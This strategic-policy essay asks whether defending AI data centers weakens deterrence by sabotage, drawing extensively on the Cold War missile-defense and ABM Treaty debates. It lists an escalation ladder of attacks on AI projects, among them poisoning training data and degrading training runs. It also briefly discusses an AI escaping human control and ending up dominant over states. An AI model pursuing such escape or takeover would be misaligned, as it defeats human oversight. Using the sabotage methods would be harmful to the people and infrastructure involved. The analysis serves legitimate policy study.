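# Would defending AI data centers undermine deterrence by sabotage?

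## Deterrence by sabotage and why it needs vulnerable data centers

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate or endanger them, and that this prospect deters such projects. The claim comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

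The threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage could succeed. A government that defends its AI data centers with interceptor missiles, builds them underground or secures them against hackers may therefore weaken the deterrence that MAIM describes. This is disputed, and the dispute resembles the one over missile defense that preceded the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

### Why a few buildings matter so much

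Developers train the most capable AI models by running many thousands of specialized chips together. The chips exchange results constantly, so builders prefer to put them on one site or a few well-connected ones, which leaves an attacker who wants to stop a frontier project with few targets to hit. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that the hardware for frontier work costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to move underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

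The list may not stay short. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that more efficient algorithms, better chips and training spread over many places will eventually make big data centers dispensable, even for work beyond the current frontier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a rival can spot and sabotage a very large training run fairly easily, but may get no warning if a dangerous capability takes only a little extra training on an existing model. The argument for MAIM applies only while the big sites still matter, and nobody knows how long that will be.

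Governments are usually thought to have two reasons to attack a superintelligence project, which is an effort to build AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is fear of domination. A state with sole access to such a system might design new weapons faster than other states could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might even undo nuclear deterrence, and they doubt that American promises of peaceful use would reassure Russia, for example. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses a military advantage gained through AI to undermine another country's survival. The second reason is fear that the builders will lose control of the AI. That danger hardly depends on who the builders are, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung connect the two fears in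 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They argue that a state with a decisive lead could turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but that an AI beyond human control might end up at the top instead.

There are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. To be safe from retaliation, a state would have to neutralize nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempt to do so. But MAIM depends on whether governments believe superintelligence would bring domination. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about crises, in which even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

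Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang single out intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously, as an activity worth deterring. By their own accounts, the leading laboratories had moved partway toward it by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated September 6, claims that the company has a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range took at least one human intervention. Anthropic published its own index later in September. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI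 research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" here means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Both companies assessed their own progress, so the figures deserve some caution. Neither claims to have achieved intelligence recursion, but a foreign intelligence service reading these figures would have reason to start planning for it.

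### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

Under MAIM, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's superintelligence project in order to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, meaning those that could upset the balance of power or escape control. The threat is less symmetrical than the word "mutual" suggests. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means, and a state with no serious project of its own has little to fear from sabotage in return.

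MAIM threatens preemption rather than retaliation after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state disrupts the project once it sees an imminent danger, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The victim doesn't need to know who the saboteur is, because a developer who expects the project to fail has a reason to hold back either way. A maiming attack, meaning any attack that aims to disable or delay a rival's AI project, hits the project it is supposed to prevent, so protecting that project directly weakens the threat.

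The attacks form an escalation ladder, an ordered series of hostile steps from spying to open war:

- Espionage comes first, since a state has to know what its rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage follows. An insider or a hacker spoils training data or quietly degrades a training run, and the developers may not notice at once.
- Overt cyberattacks disrupt the project visibly, for instance by disabling a data center's cooling or power.
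- Kinetic attacks are physical strikes on the data centers. The three authors treat these as a last resort.
- Broader hostilities threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's own list goes further, including the assassination of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end of that list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure whether milder methods will work find out whether harsher ones are necessary.

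Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call deterrence by sabotage the default condition because, in their view, it needs no treaty. They argue that governments already have a motive to sabotage rivals, that sabotage is comparatively easy, and that governments only have to recognize the position they are in. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Delaney separates this prediction from the accompanying recommendation, which is that the safest route to superintelligence is a slow joint advance under the continuing threat of sabotage. One can accept the prediction without accepting that this route is the safest.

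He is not very confident of the prediction either. He puts at about 70 percent the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment from a unilateral American superintelligence, at 60 percent the chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and at 60 percent the chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give

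0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The factors are one analyst's estimates, and their product is only as reliable as those estimates. If they are right, though, the restraint that defenses might undermine more likely than not doesn't exist anyway.

The trigger for sabotage is another weakness. MIRI objects that recursion is about the latest possible moment to react, that it could move too fast for a rival to notice, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter, and cite the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though nobody has said exactly what the response would be. The analogy helps them less than they suppose, because taking down a power grid is a discrete event that everyone would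 notice, unlike the gradual automation of research.

### Denial, punishment and the two kinds of stability

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. MIRI's example is arming an ally so that it can better resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm, such as economic sanctions against an aggressor, that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes deterrence by punishment to protect American AI, with commitments to impose sanctions and diplomatic consequences on anyone who attacks its infrastructure.

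MAIM relies mostly on denial, because sabotage makes the project itself fail. Only attacks on a rival's other assets count as punishment. MIRI suspects that denial will be too weak, because developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy, so sabotage only delays the project. That may not deter a state that believes it is racing for its survival. If denial fails, governments would rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

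An owner who protects a data center with a bunker is also practicing deterrence by denial, in this case against sabotage. The owner sees the bunker as a deterrent, while a rival sees it as a way to escape deterrence. Much of the disagreement about defenses starts from this difference.

Those defenses can be active or passive. Active defense intercepts or disrupts an attack under way, as when a missile battery shoots down a drone headed for a data center. Passive defense reduces the damage an attack can do, as when an operator keeps spare transformers so that losing one does not stop the computers.

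Strategists judge such measures by their effect on two kinds of stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side gains by attacking first during a crisis, as is roughly the case between two navies that can't find each other's missile submarines. Arms-race stability holds when neither side's purchases push the other to build more, as when one country buys new coastal patrol boats and its neighbor sees no need to respond. In the nuclear debate, opponents of missile defense appealed to both kinds. Their case rested on mutual vulnerability, in which each side can damage what the other most needs and neither can prevent it. MAIM applies the same condition to AI projects.

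### The authors' case against hardening

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare defenses around AI projects to anti-ballistic missiles, the interceptors that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the ABM Treaty for fear that a working shield would undermine deterrence. They consider hardening, which means making a project more difficult to disable, both prohibitively costly and unwise, and warn that even rumors of it could frighten a rival. They recommend that states reach formal understandings against it.

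These claims are slightly in tension. If hardening costs too much for anyone to attempt, an agreement to forbid it is hardly necessary. The advice makes more sense if costs could fall, or if some partial protection is affordable and a rival might mistake it for the start of something larger. The cost estimates also cover only burial, which is one of several options. The remark about rumors applies most broadly, because it doesn't depend on the defenses working. Even an unfinished tunnel that would never have protected anything could persuade a nervous government that it was running out of time to act.

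Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja narrowed the advice, saying that states should avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which leaves room for milder measures. They also argue that a rival that hardens its projects while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its belligerent intentions, and that others could then justifiably consider stronger steps. That inference is risky because a government might fortify a data center against terrorists, or against the missiles it expects in an ordinary war, and a rival looking at satellite pictures could not easily tell why.

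Nobody in this debate proposes leaving data centers unprotected. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, say security has to be strong enough to keep dangerous AI from spreading to non-state actors, yet weak enough that states can watch and sabotage each other's projects. They also ask, as a question for research, whether countries could agree to ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centers in remote places with less than the highest grade of cybersecurity, while people who prefer the race should want hardened sites and training spread over many of them.

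### The argument in five premises

The following case against defending data centers is a reconstruction, based on the MAIM paper's remarks on hardening and the Cold War reasoning the paper borrows. Each of its steps can be tested.

1. Rivals can now disable each other's superintelligence projects.
2. This ability restrains them from pursuing such projects.
3. Defenses at data centers lower the chance that a maiming attack succeeds.
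4. The rival cannot cheaply offset those defenses.
5. The rival will therefore race, strike earlier or escalate further.

Conclusion: defending data centers is destabilizing.

Critics already contest the first two premises, which describe the present. MIRI's essay reports on tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but both carried on. The essay's author had yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes brought AI development to a halt, though he admits that the sample is small. If real governments behaved the same way, sabotage would slow AI progress without deterring them from pursuing it, and defenses would reduce the delay without undermining deterrence.

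The third premise is in tension with the first, because the argument needs data centers that are fragile today but that defenses could make noticeably less fragile at a price somebody would pay. If no affordable defense works, protecting the sites mostly wastes money, and only the warning about rumors still holds. The fourth premise matters because an attacker could fire more missiles than the interceptors can handle, or go after an employee, the power supply or the chip factory instead. Where such a substitute is cheap, defenses hardly change the chance of a successful attack and give the rival no new reason to panic.

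The three reactions in the fifth premise do different kinds of damage. A rival that speeds up its own project undermines arms-race stability. One that attacks before the defenses are finished undermines crisis stability, because waiting has become more disadvantageous. A rival that escalates further skips milder options because they no longer work. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, and carrying out that threat would risk nuclear war.

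## How missile defense was argued to weaken nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took their warning about hardened AI projects from an American dispute over missile defense in the 1960s. The anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems of the time were crude. According to *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, the interceptors carried nuclear warheads and flew toward rough coordinates supplied by large radars. By 1966 the Soviet Union was installing a system around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one to defend 25 cities. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought it would not make the country safer.

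### McNamara's argument

McNamara (1967) made his case public in the "Mutual Deterrence" speech, delivered in San Francisco on September 18. He defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike, and a first-strike capability as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. If one side acquires a first-strike capability, the other no longer has assured destruction. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The United States could therefore lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still deter, provided the rest got through. A Soviet ABM system would threaten to stop the rest, and an American one would pose the same threat to the Soviet deterrent.

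McNamara expected each side to respond by building more weapons. In the passage that the University of Toronto Libraries reproduce in *18 September 1967*, he called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" and predicted that a heavy American system would give the Soviets a strong motive to offset it with more offensive weapons. Yet in the same speech he announced a "thin" system against China. The editorial *The Wrong Race* (1967) quotes his warning that pressure would build to expand it into a heavy system against the Soviet Union.

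McNamara had given President Johnson the reasoning behind this forecast nine months earlier. The *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) record that he asked Johnson to suppose that the United States spent $10 billion on defenses, the Soviet Union did not react, and the United States then struck first. About 70 million Soviet citizens would die, but only 15 million Americans. He argued that Soviet leaders could not accept this, so they would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans even after an American first strike. The United States would then have to expand both its defenses and its offensive forces. McNamara expected this to continue for two decades and cost each side $30 billion to $40 billion, leaving neither better off.

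McNamara's best evidence was his own government's response to the new Soviet missile defenses. The journalist Whalen, in *Systems of Nuclear Defense* (1967), reported that the United States had spent more than $1 billion on advanced warheads and other devices to get past them. The next generation of American missiles would carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. In Austin, McNamara's deputy Cyrus Vance named the need to penetrate an ABM system as a reason for building the Poseidon submarine missile, and McNamara conceded that the United States had over-reacted. The Soviet defenses had provoked a large American program even though McNamara did not expect them to save a single Soviet life.

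In San Francisco, McNamara said that planners had to assume "a worst plausible case" about an adversary's capabilities. A planner who follows that rule assumes that even a doubtful missile defense might work, and buys weapons accordingly. The concern in the MAIM paper about rumors of hardening relies on the same reasoning.

In "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems", a March 1968 article in *Scientific American*, the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained why attacking missiles would defeat a missile defense. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and radar may not tell them apart. An attacker can also release clouds of metal strips, jam the radars, or blind them with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. These measures are cheap compared with interceptors and radars. Garwin and Bethe feared that even a light system would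 create the illusion of an effective defense and lead to demand for a far more expensive one.

John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted the ABM system, but his own figures supported McNamara's argument. In Austin, during a discussion of new missiles, McConnell said that $2.5 million of American spending on offense could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defense, a ratio of 1 to 32. McNamara replied that this was exactly the point he had been making about ABM.

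### Kosygin's objection

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, disagreed. He had discussed the matter with the British government in London in February 1967. According to notes the State Department (1967) took from the British record, Kosygin said he fully understood that defenses on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other. He still found the argument repellent, and asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He thought a country that built defenses without adding offensive weapons was concerned with defense. He also predicted that if the two sides gave up ABM systems, they would spend the money they saved on offensive ones.

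Johnson brought McNamara to his summit with Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June so that he could make the case in person. Over lunch on June 23, McNamara proposed limits on both offense and defense. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin was willing to consider the arms race as a whole but complained of a "commercial approach". That afternoon he said he was still shocked by McNamara's earlier remark that offensive weapons were cheaper. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he again refused to discuss defensive systems alone, and he doubted that disarmament talks could achieve much while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

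The setting may have made things worse. The lunch broke up before McNamara finished. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has a letter from that August in which a Soviet contact says that the large audience had inhibited McNamara and that he should have spoken to Kosygin privately.

Kosygin had a motive to resist McNamara's argument, since his country was building a missile defense system and, as he told the British, was doing more on missile defense than the Americans. But he accepted that such a system could alarm a rival, and still denied that defense was the problem. A government can understand that its missile defenses will alarm a rival and build them anyway because it considers the rival's weapons the underlying problem. The Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting ABM systems five years later. Its leaders may have accepted McNamara's view by then, or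 they may have feared losing a defensive race to American technology.

### The first-strike arithmetic

McNamara's casualty figures also support a second argument, about crises. They describe a war in which the United States strikes first, and a defense is worth far more to the side that strikes first. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.8 probability of stopping one warhead, so together they would stop about 80. Its rival has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy all but 100 of them.

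| Warheads that reach the country | No defense | 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Rival fires its intact force | 1,000 | 920 |
| Rival fires what survives a first strike | 100 | 20 |

The interceptors would stop only 8 percent of the warheads from an intact force, but 80 percent of those that survived a first strike. A leader who would never accept 100 nuclear explosions on his own cities might, in a desperate enough crisis, risk 20. The rival can make the same calculation, so if it thinks an attack is coming, it has a reason to fire while its force is still intact. Knowing this, the first side has even more reason to attack quickly. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

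In the table, striking first spares the country 900 warheads with or without interceptors, because 1,000 minus 100 equals 920 minus 20. Interceptors add to the advantage of striking first only because the first warheads to land do more harm than later ones. The first few dozen would wreck a country, so the last few hundred would mostly hit ruins. Reducing the retaliation from 100 warheads to 20 therefore prevents much more harm than reducing it from 1,000 to 920. Anyone who thinks 20 nuclear explosions are as unacceptable as 100 has no reason to fear that interceptors will tempt a country to strike first.

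The same example shows how the two arguments reinforce each other. Suppose the rival still insists on being able to land 100 warheads after a first strike. With the interceptors in place, it needs 180 warheads to survive that strike. If only a tenth of its force survives, it has to own 1,800 warheads, so 100 interceptors have led it to build 800 more. It could avoid building any by hiding its missiles better, so that 18 percent survive instead of 10. The size of the arms race therefore depends on how the rival responds as well as on how well the interceptors work.

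The arms-race argument assumes that the rival can and will overcome the defense, whereas the crisis argument assumes that the defense works at least well enough to stop a weakened retaliation. Both cannot be true at the same time, but they can be true in succession if a shield works for some years until the rival catches up. The case against defending AI data centers is closer to the crisis argument, since its fourth premise is that the rival *cannot* cheaply offset the defenses. McNamara, Garwin and Bethe thought that a rival could cheaply offset missile defenses.

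### Why silos were different from cities

McNamara objected to only some uses of interceptors. In his *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, he distinguished five purposes for an ABM system: protecting cities from China, protecting the land-based Minuteman missiles from a Soviet attack, guarding against an accidental launch, discouraging nuclear blackmail with one or a few missiles, and protecting cities from a heavy Soviet attack. In Austin he called limited systems for the first four "rational". Only a system for the fifth would take away the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate.

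Missile silos hold the weapons a country would retaliate with. Suppose the side that fears attack moved the 100 interceptors from the example to its silo fields, and each of the 900 warheads that would have destroyed a missile became a target for them. The interceptors would stop 80, so 180 missiles would survive instead of 100. The attacker would gain less from striking first, while its own cities would be as exposed as before and its deterrent would be intact. Strategists who called city defense destabilizing could therefore welcome silo defense on the same reasoning.

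Silos are also easier to defend than cities. If one warhead in five gets through to a silo field, the owner loses only some of its missiles, but the same leakage over cities would kill millions. A hardened silo can survive a near miss, so the defender can wait to fire until the warheads enter the atmosphere, where air drag separates them from the light decoys that Garwin and Bethe described.

Keeping the two uses apart was hard, partly for political reasons. McNamara told Johnson that an ABM system for missiles alone would create an impulse "to protect people, not missiles". Vance doubted that a plan for 25 cities could last, because other cities would demand the same protection and turn a $10 billion program into a $20 billion one. A State Department history also lists the limited number of protected cities among the proposed system's main domestic weaknesses. People did not always want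 interceptors nearby, either. *Preponderance Lost* notes that New Jersey residents took little comfort from launchers that could make their neighborhoods targets.

Defending missile fields also posed a technical difficulty, because a large radar that guards a missile field can support interceptors elsewhere, and a rival may see it as the first piece of a national shield. When Richard Nixon shifted the program toward defending missile fields in March 1969, the Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed both his "piece-meal deployment" and the original plan to defend cities, although its staff had prepared a background paper on using ABM to protect retaliatory forces.

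### The case for defense

The Joint Chiefs disagreed with McNamara from the start. Their chairman, Earle Wheeler, told Johnson in Austin that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet reaction. Building more offensive weapons would divert scarce Soviet resources, fitting missiles with multiple warheads would mean a smaller explosive in each, and Soviet planners could never be sure what the interceptors would stop. Wheeler described deterrence as a state of mind and argued that this uncertainty would strengthen it. He estimated that the system might save 30 million to 50 million lives in a nuclear war. McNamara replied that an intelligence estimate and an Air Force study had concluded that the Soviet Union would have to react.

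The argument depended almost entirely on how the Soviets would respond to an American defense. Time's *The ABM* gives estimates that one version of the system would cut American deaths in a nuclear war from as many as 120 million to 40 million, and a more expensive version to 30 million. These estimates assume that Soviet forces stayed at their 1967 level. If the Soviets added enough warheads and decoys, the system would save fewer lives, or none. Time also noted that some experts rejected the assumption that an attacker can always offset a defense cheaply and easily.

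Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist at the Hudson Institute, made a more fundamental objection in *The Case for Missile Defense*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April 1969. He objected to deliberately leaving both populations exposed. He argued that a government's duty was to protect its own people, and he valued American lives saved above Soviet lives threatened. He also rejected the claim that missile defense had to lead to an arms race. The two powers could cap their offensive forces and put their effort into defense, leaving each less able to destroy the other. Brennan later popularized the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to criticize the policy.

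Under Brennan's proposal, two countries that disarmed while building up their missile defenses would at some point each have few enough warheads, and enough interceptors, for a first strike to look promising. Getting through that stage safely would take close coordination between governments that distrust each other. But this objection applies to the transition, and Brennan was surely right that a world in which neither side could devastate the other would be better than one in which both could.

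In *The Politics of ABM*, Wildavsky (1969) observed that supporters of the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, who had tended to believe in the prevailing doctrine of deterrence, were now attacking it, while opponents on the left who had once doubted the doctrine now embraced it. Arguments from stability on either side therefore call for some caution, since people may have adopted them because they suited a position they already held.

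Nitze was among the program's supporters. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze* (1987), he recalled founding a committee with Dean Acheson and Albert Wohlstetter in 1969 to back it in the Senate. By February 1985 he was an adviser to the Reagan administration, whose plan for a shield partly based in space was under debate. Speaking in Philadelphia that month, he set two conditions for any new defense. It must be survivable, since otherwise it would be a tempting target for a first strike. It must also be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense costs less than adding the offense needed to overcome it.

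Each condition addresses one of the two arguments. A defense that can survive attack gives the enemy less reason to strike early in a crisis, and one that is cheaper to expand than to defeat gives the enemy no reason to enter an arms race. A defense with McConnell's ratio of 1 to 32 would have failed the second condition by a wide margin. But meeting both conditions does not remove the danger in the table above. An effective shield over only one side's cities would still make a first strike more attractive to that side, and the problem would last because the rival could not offset the shield. Nitze's conditions work best if both sides acquire such defenses at about the same pace, as he hoped they would.

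In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, the physicists Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) expected that Reagan's program would probably never protect the whole country but would still set off a major expansion of the arms race.

### What the 1972 treaty banned and allowed

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, which barred both from defending their whole territory against strategic ballistic missiles or laying the base for such a defense. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut down its system there in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

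Garwin (2001), in *Missile Defense*, wrote that the treaty codified the mutual vulnerability the two countries had already lived with for years. Its terms only partly follow the reasoning described above. The limit of 100 interceptors kept any defense small compared with a superpower's retaliation, and allowing a site to defend missile silos fit the view that such defenses were acceptable. Defending a capital is harder to justify this way, although protecting the national leadership may help ensure that someone survives to order retaliation.

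The treaty also restricted the testing and development of mobile and space-based systems. But according to The New York Review of Books, scientists on both sides kept working on lasers, particle beams and better interceptors, encouraged by military chiefs who had doubted the wisdom of the treaty.

### What happened afterward

The offensive buildup seems to have sped up after the ABM Treaty removed most missile defenses, though it should have slowed if defenses had been driving it. In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500. By 1990 each had more than 10,000 under the counting rules of the START arms treaty. The agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries filled their missiles with MIRVs. Kosygin's prediction in London that the savings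 would go into offensive weapons proved fairly accurate.

The buildup might have been even larger without the treaty, as its defenders can argue, but this can't be tested. The growth still shows that offensive arms races have causes other than missile defense, including the wish to destroy the other side's silos, rivalry between military services, and the momentum of programs already under way. MIRV programs began partly as an answer to Soviet defenses and continued after the treaty capped those defenses.

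Britain offers a clearer example of action and reaction. Its deterrent consisted of a few submarines, with only one or two at sea at a time, so even Moscow's small permitted defense threatened it. Britain responded with Chevaline, a costly project to fit its Polaris missiles with decoys and hardened warheads. The United States had thousands of warheads and much less to fear from the same interceptors. This fits the table, because the effect of a defense depends on the number of interceptors relative to the number of warheads likely to survive and arrive.

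The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, which created a second test. Rathjens and Kaysen describe how President George W. Bush ordered interceptors for Alaska and California, with the first sites due to operate in 2004. They likened this to Johnson's decision in 1967 and thought that protecting the population in the near term was as unlikely as it had been then.

Russia did not rush to build more nuclear weapons in response. The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, it abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Yet its deployed strategic warheads continued to decline, and the New START treaty of 2010 limited each country to 1,550. But in March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as Russia's answer to the end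 of the ABM Treaty and to American defenses. He had other reasons to show them off, and some of the programs may well have gone ahead anyway. Still, weapons that avoid the path of a ballistic missile are expensive, and Russia's choice to develop them suggests that it was worried about interceptors.

China had more to worry about. Around 2002 it had only about 20 missiles able to reach the continental United States, and the American system eventually grew to 44 interceptors. If two interceptors engaged each of 20 single-warhead missiles, and each had an independent 0.8 chance of success, the expected number of warheads getting through would be

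20 × 0.2² = 0.8.

Real interceptors do worse than this, especially against decoys, but a Chinese planner who assumed the worst could not rely on that. By the mid-2020s the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads, and commercial satellite images had revealed about 300 new missile silos. The timing fits the theory loosely at best, because most of the expansion came well over a decade after the American withdrawal. China could also have been reacting to more accurate American offensive weapons or preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. American missile defense plausibly contributed to the buildup, but the available record does not show how much.

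Scholars are similarly divided over the theory. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), largely accept its logic. They conclude that the United States should not try to preserve the ability to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack, using defenses together with strikes on Chinese forces. They argue that the benefits would be modest and hard to sustain as China responded, and that the attempt would strain relations and add pressure to escalate in a crisis.

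Robert Powell puts less weight on the temptation to launch an all-out first strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003), he treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which each side runs a rising risk of disaster until one gives way. A defense reduces the damage its owner would suffer in a disaster, so the owner can hold out longer. The opponent may then back down sooner, but if it doesn't, the confrontation can reach a higher risk than it would without the defense. On this account, a defense can strengthen its owner's bargaining position and still make a nuclear attack more likely.

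Brendan Rittenhouse Green goes further in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a history of nuclear competition in the later Cold War. He argues that American leaders thought the nuclear balance could shift despite mutual vulnerability, and sought advantages in accuracy, intelligence and hunting submarines. He also argues that they used arms control to steer competition toward areas where American technology was strongest. McNamara had hoped that if each side accepted its vulnerability, both would have less reason to compete. If Green is right, the United States signed a treaty that preserved its vulnerability but kept trying to escape that vulnerability by other means.

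## Whether a data center resembles a city, a missile silo or an enrichment plant

In the missile defense debate, interceptors protecting a city threatened the other side's ability to retaliate, while interceptors protecting a silo field helped preserve the owner's ability to retaliate. How that debate applies to AI depends on what a data center most resembles. If it is a hostage, as cities are under nuclear deterrence, defending it is harmful. If it is part of the forces a country would retaliate with, as a missile silo is, defending it makes the rivalry more stable. It might also resemble a plant that enriches uranium for a future bomb. Defending it would then give the rival a reason to act before the bomb is ready.

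### Hostage, retaliatory force or weapons plant

A city serves as a hostage because its government values it and cannot protect it. Frontier data centers fit this description fairly well today. A government that could protect its own data centers while still threatening its rival's would be freer to take risks.

But threatening a hostage deters a state only if the state can keep the hostage safe by complying. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses about as much by halting AI development as by suffering a maiming attack, since it loses the program either way. This seems too strong for a data center with other uses. A company that calls off an autonomous research run keeps its building, chips and customers, which it would lose in a missile strike. The threat therefore works partly as punishment, and the more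 the site is worth apart from the forbidden project, the more it resembles a city.

The comparison with a silo starts from the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War. He argues that peace held because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing practice. He wants hardened and dispersed AI infrastructure to provide something like the guaranteed retaliation of that period. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilized the superpower rivalry when it recommends a more resilient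 AI ecosystem.

Mazarr is right about the Cold War, but a data center doesn't serve the same purpose as a missile. If China destroyed an American training campus, the United States could still retaliate with its existing missiles, submarines and cyber units. Losing the campus would weaken retaliation only if those forces depended on AI running there. Protecting a weapon also doesn't always make a rivalry more stable. An AI that could locate every Chinese missile submarine would threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and putting that AI in a bunker would do little to reassure China.

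An enrichment plant is a target because of what it will produce. It is harming nobody when it is attacked, and its owner can usually point to a peaceful use, since reactors also need enriched uranium. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches the low enrichment that power reactors use, so a country with a civilian program may be close to a bomb. MIRI describes a similarly short "breakout" distance in AI. Its example is the step from autonomous software development, which nobody objects to, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

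### Preemption and retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a comparison with American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, which likens a data center to an enrichment plant. In their reply of September 2025, they call the parallel with mutual assured destruction, which rests on retaliation, "pedagogical" and say that the case for MAIM depends on features particular to AI. The people who proposed MAIM had earlier drawn a nuclear parallel in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected the threat of "preemptive sabotage" to produce stability like that of the nuclear era.

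Strategists often call an attack on a weapons plant preventive, because it removes a threat that would mature later, whereas a preemptive attack forestalls one that the other side is about to launch. Mazarr, for example, writes of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a project close to superintelligence is an imminent threat, and they do argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Either way, a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds and, if the owner is digging a bunker, preferably before the computers are installed in it. A retaliating state has no such deadline, because its submarines can strike the same cities next week as today.

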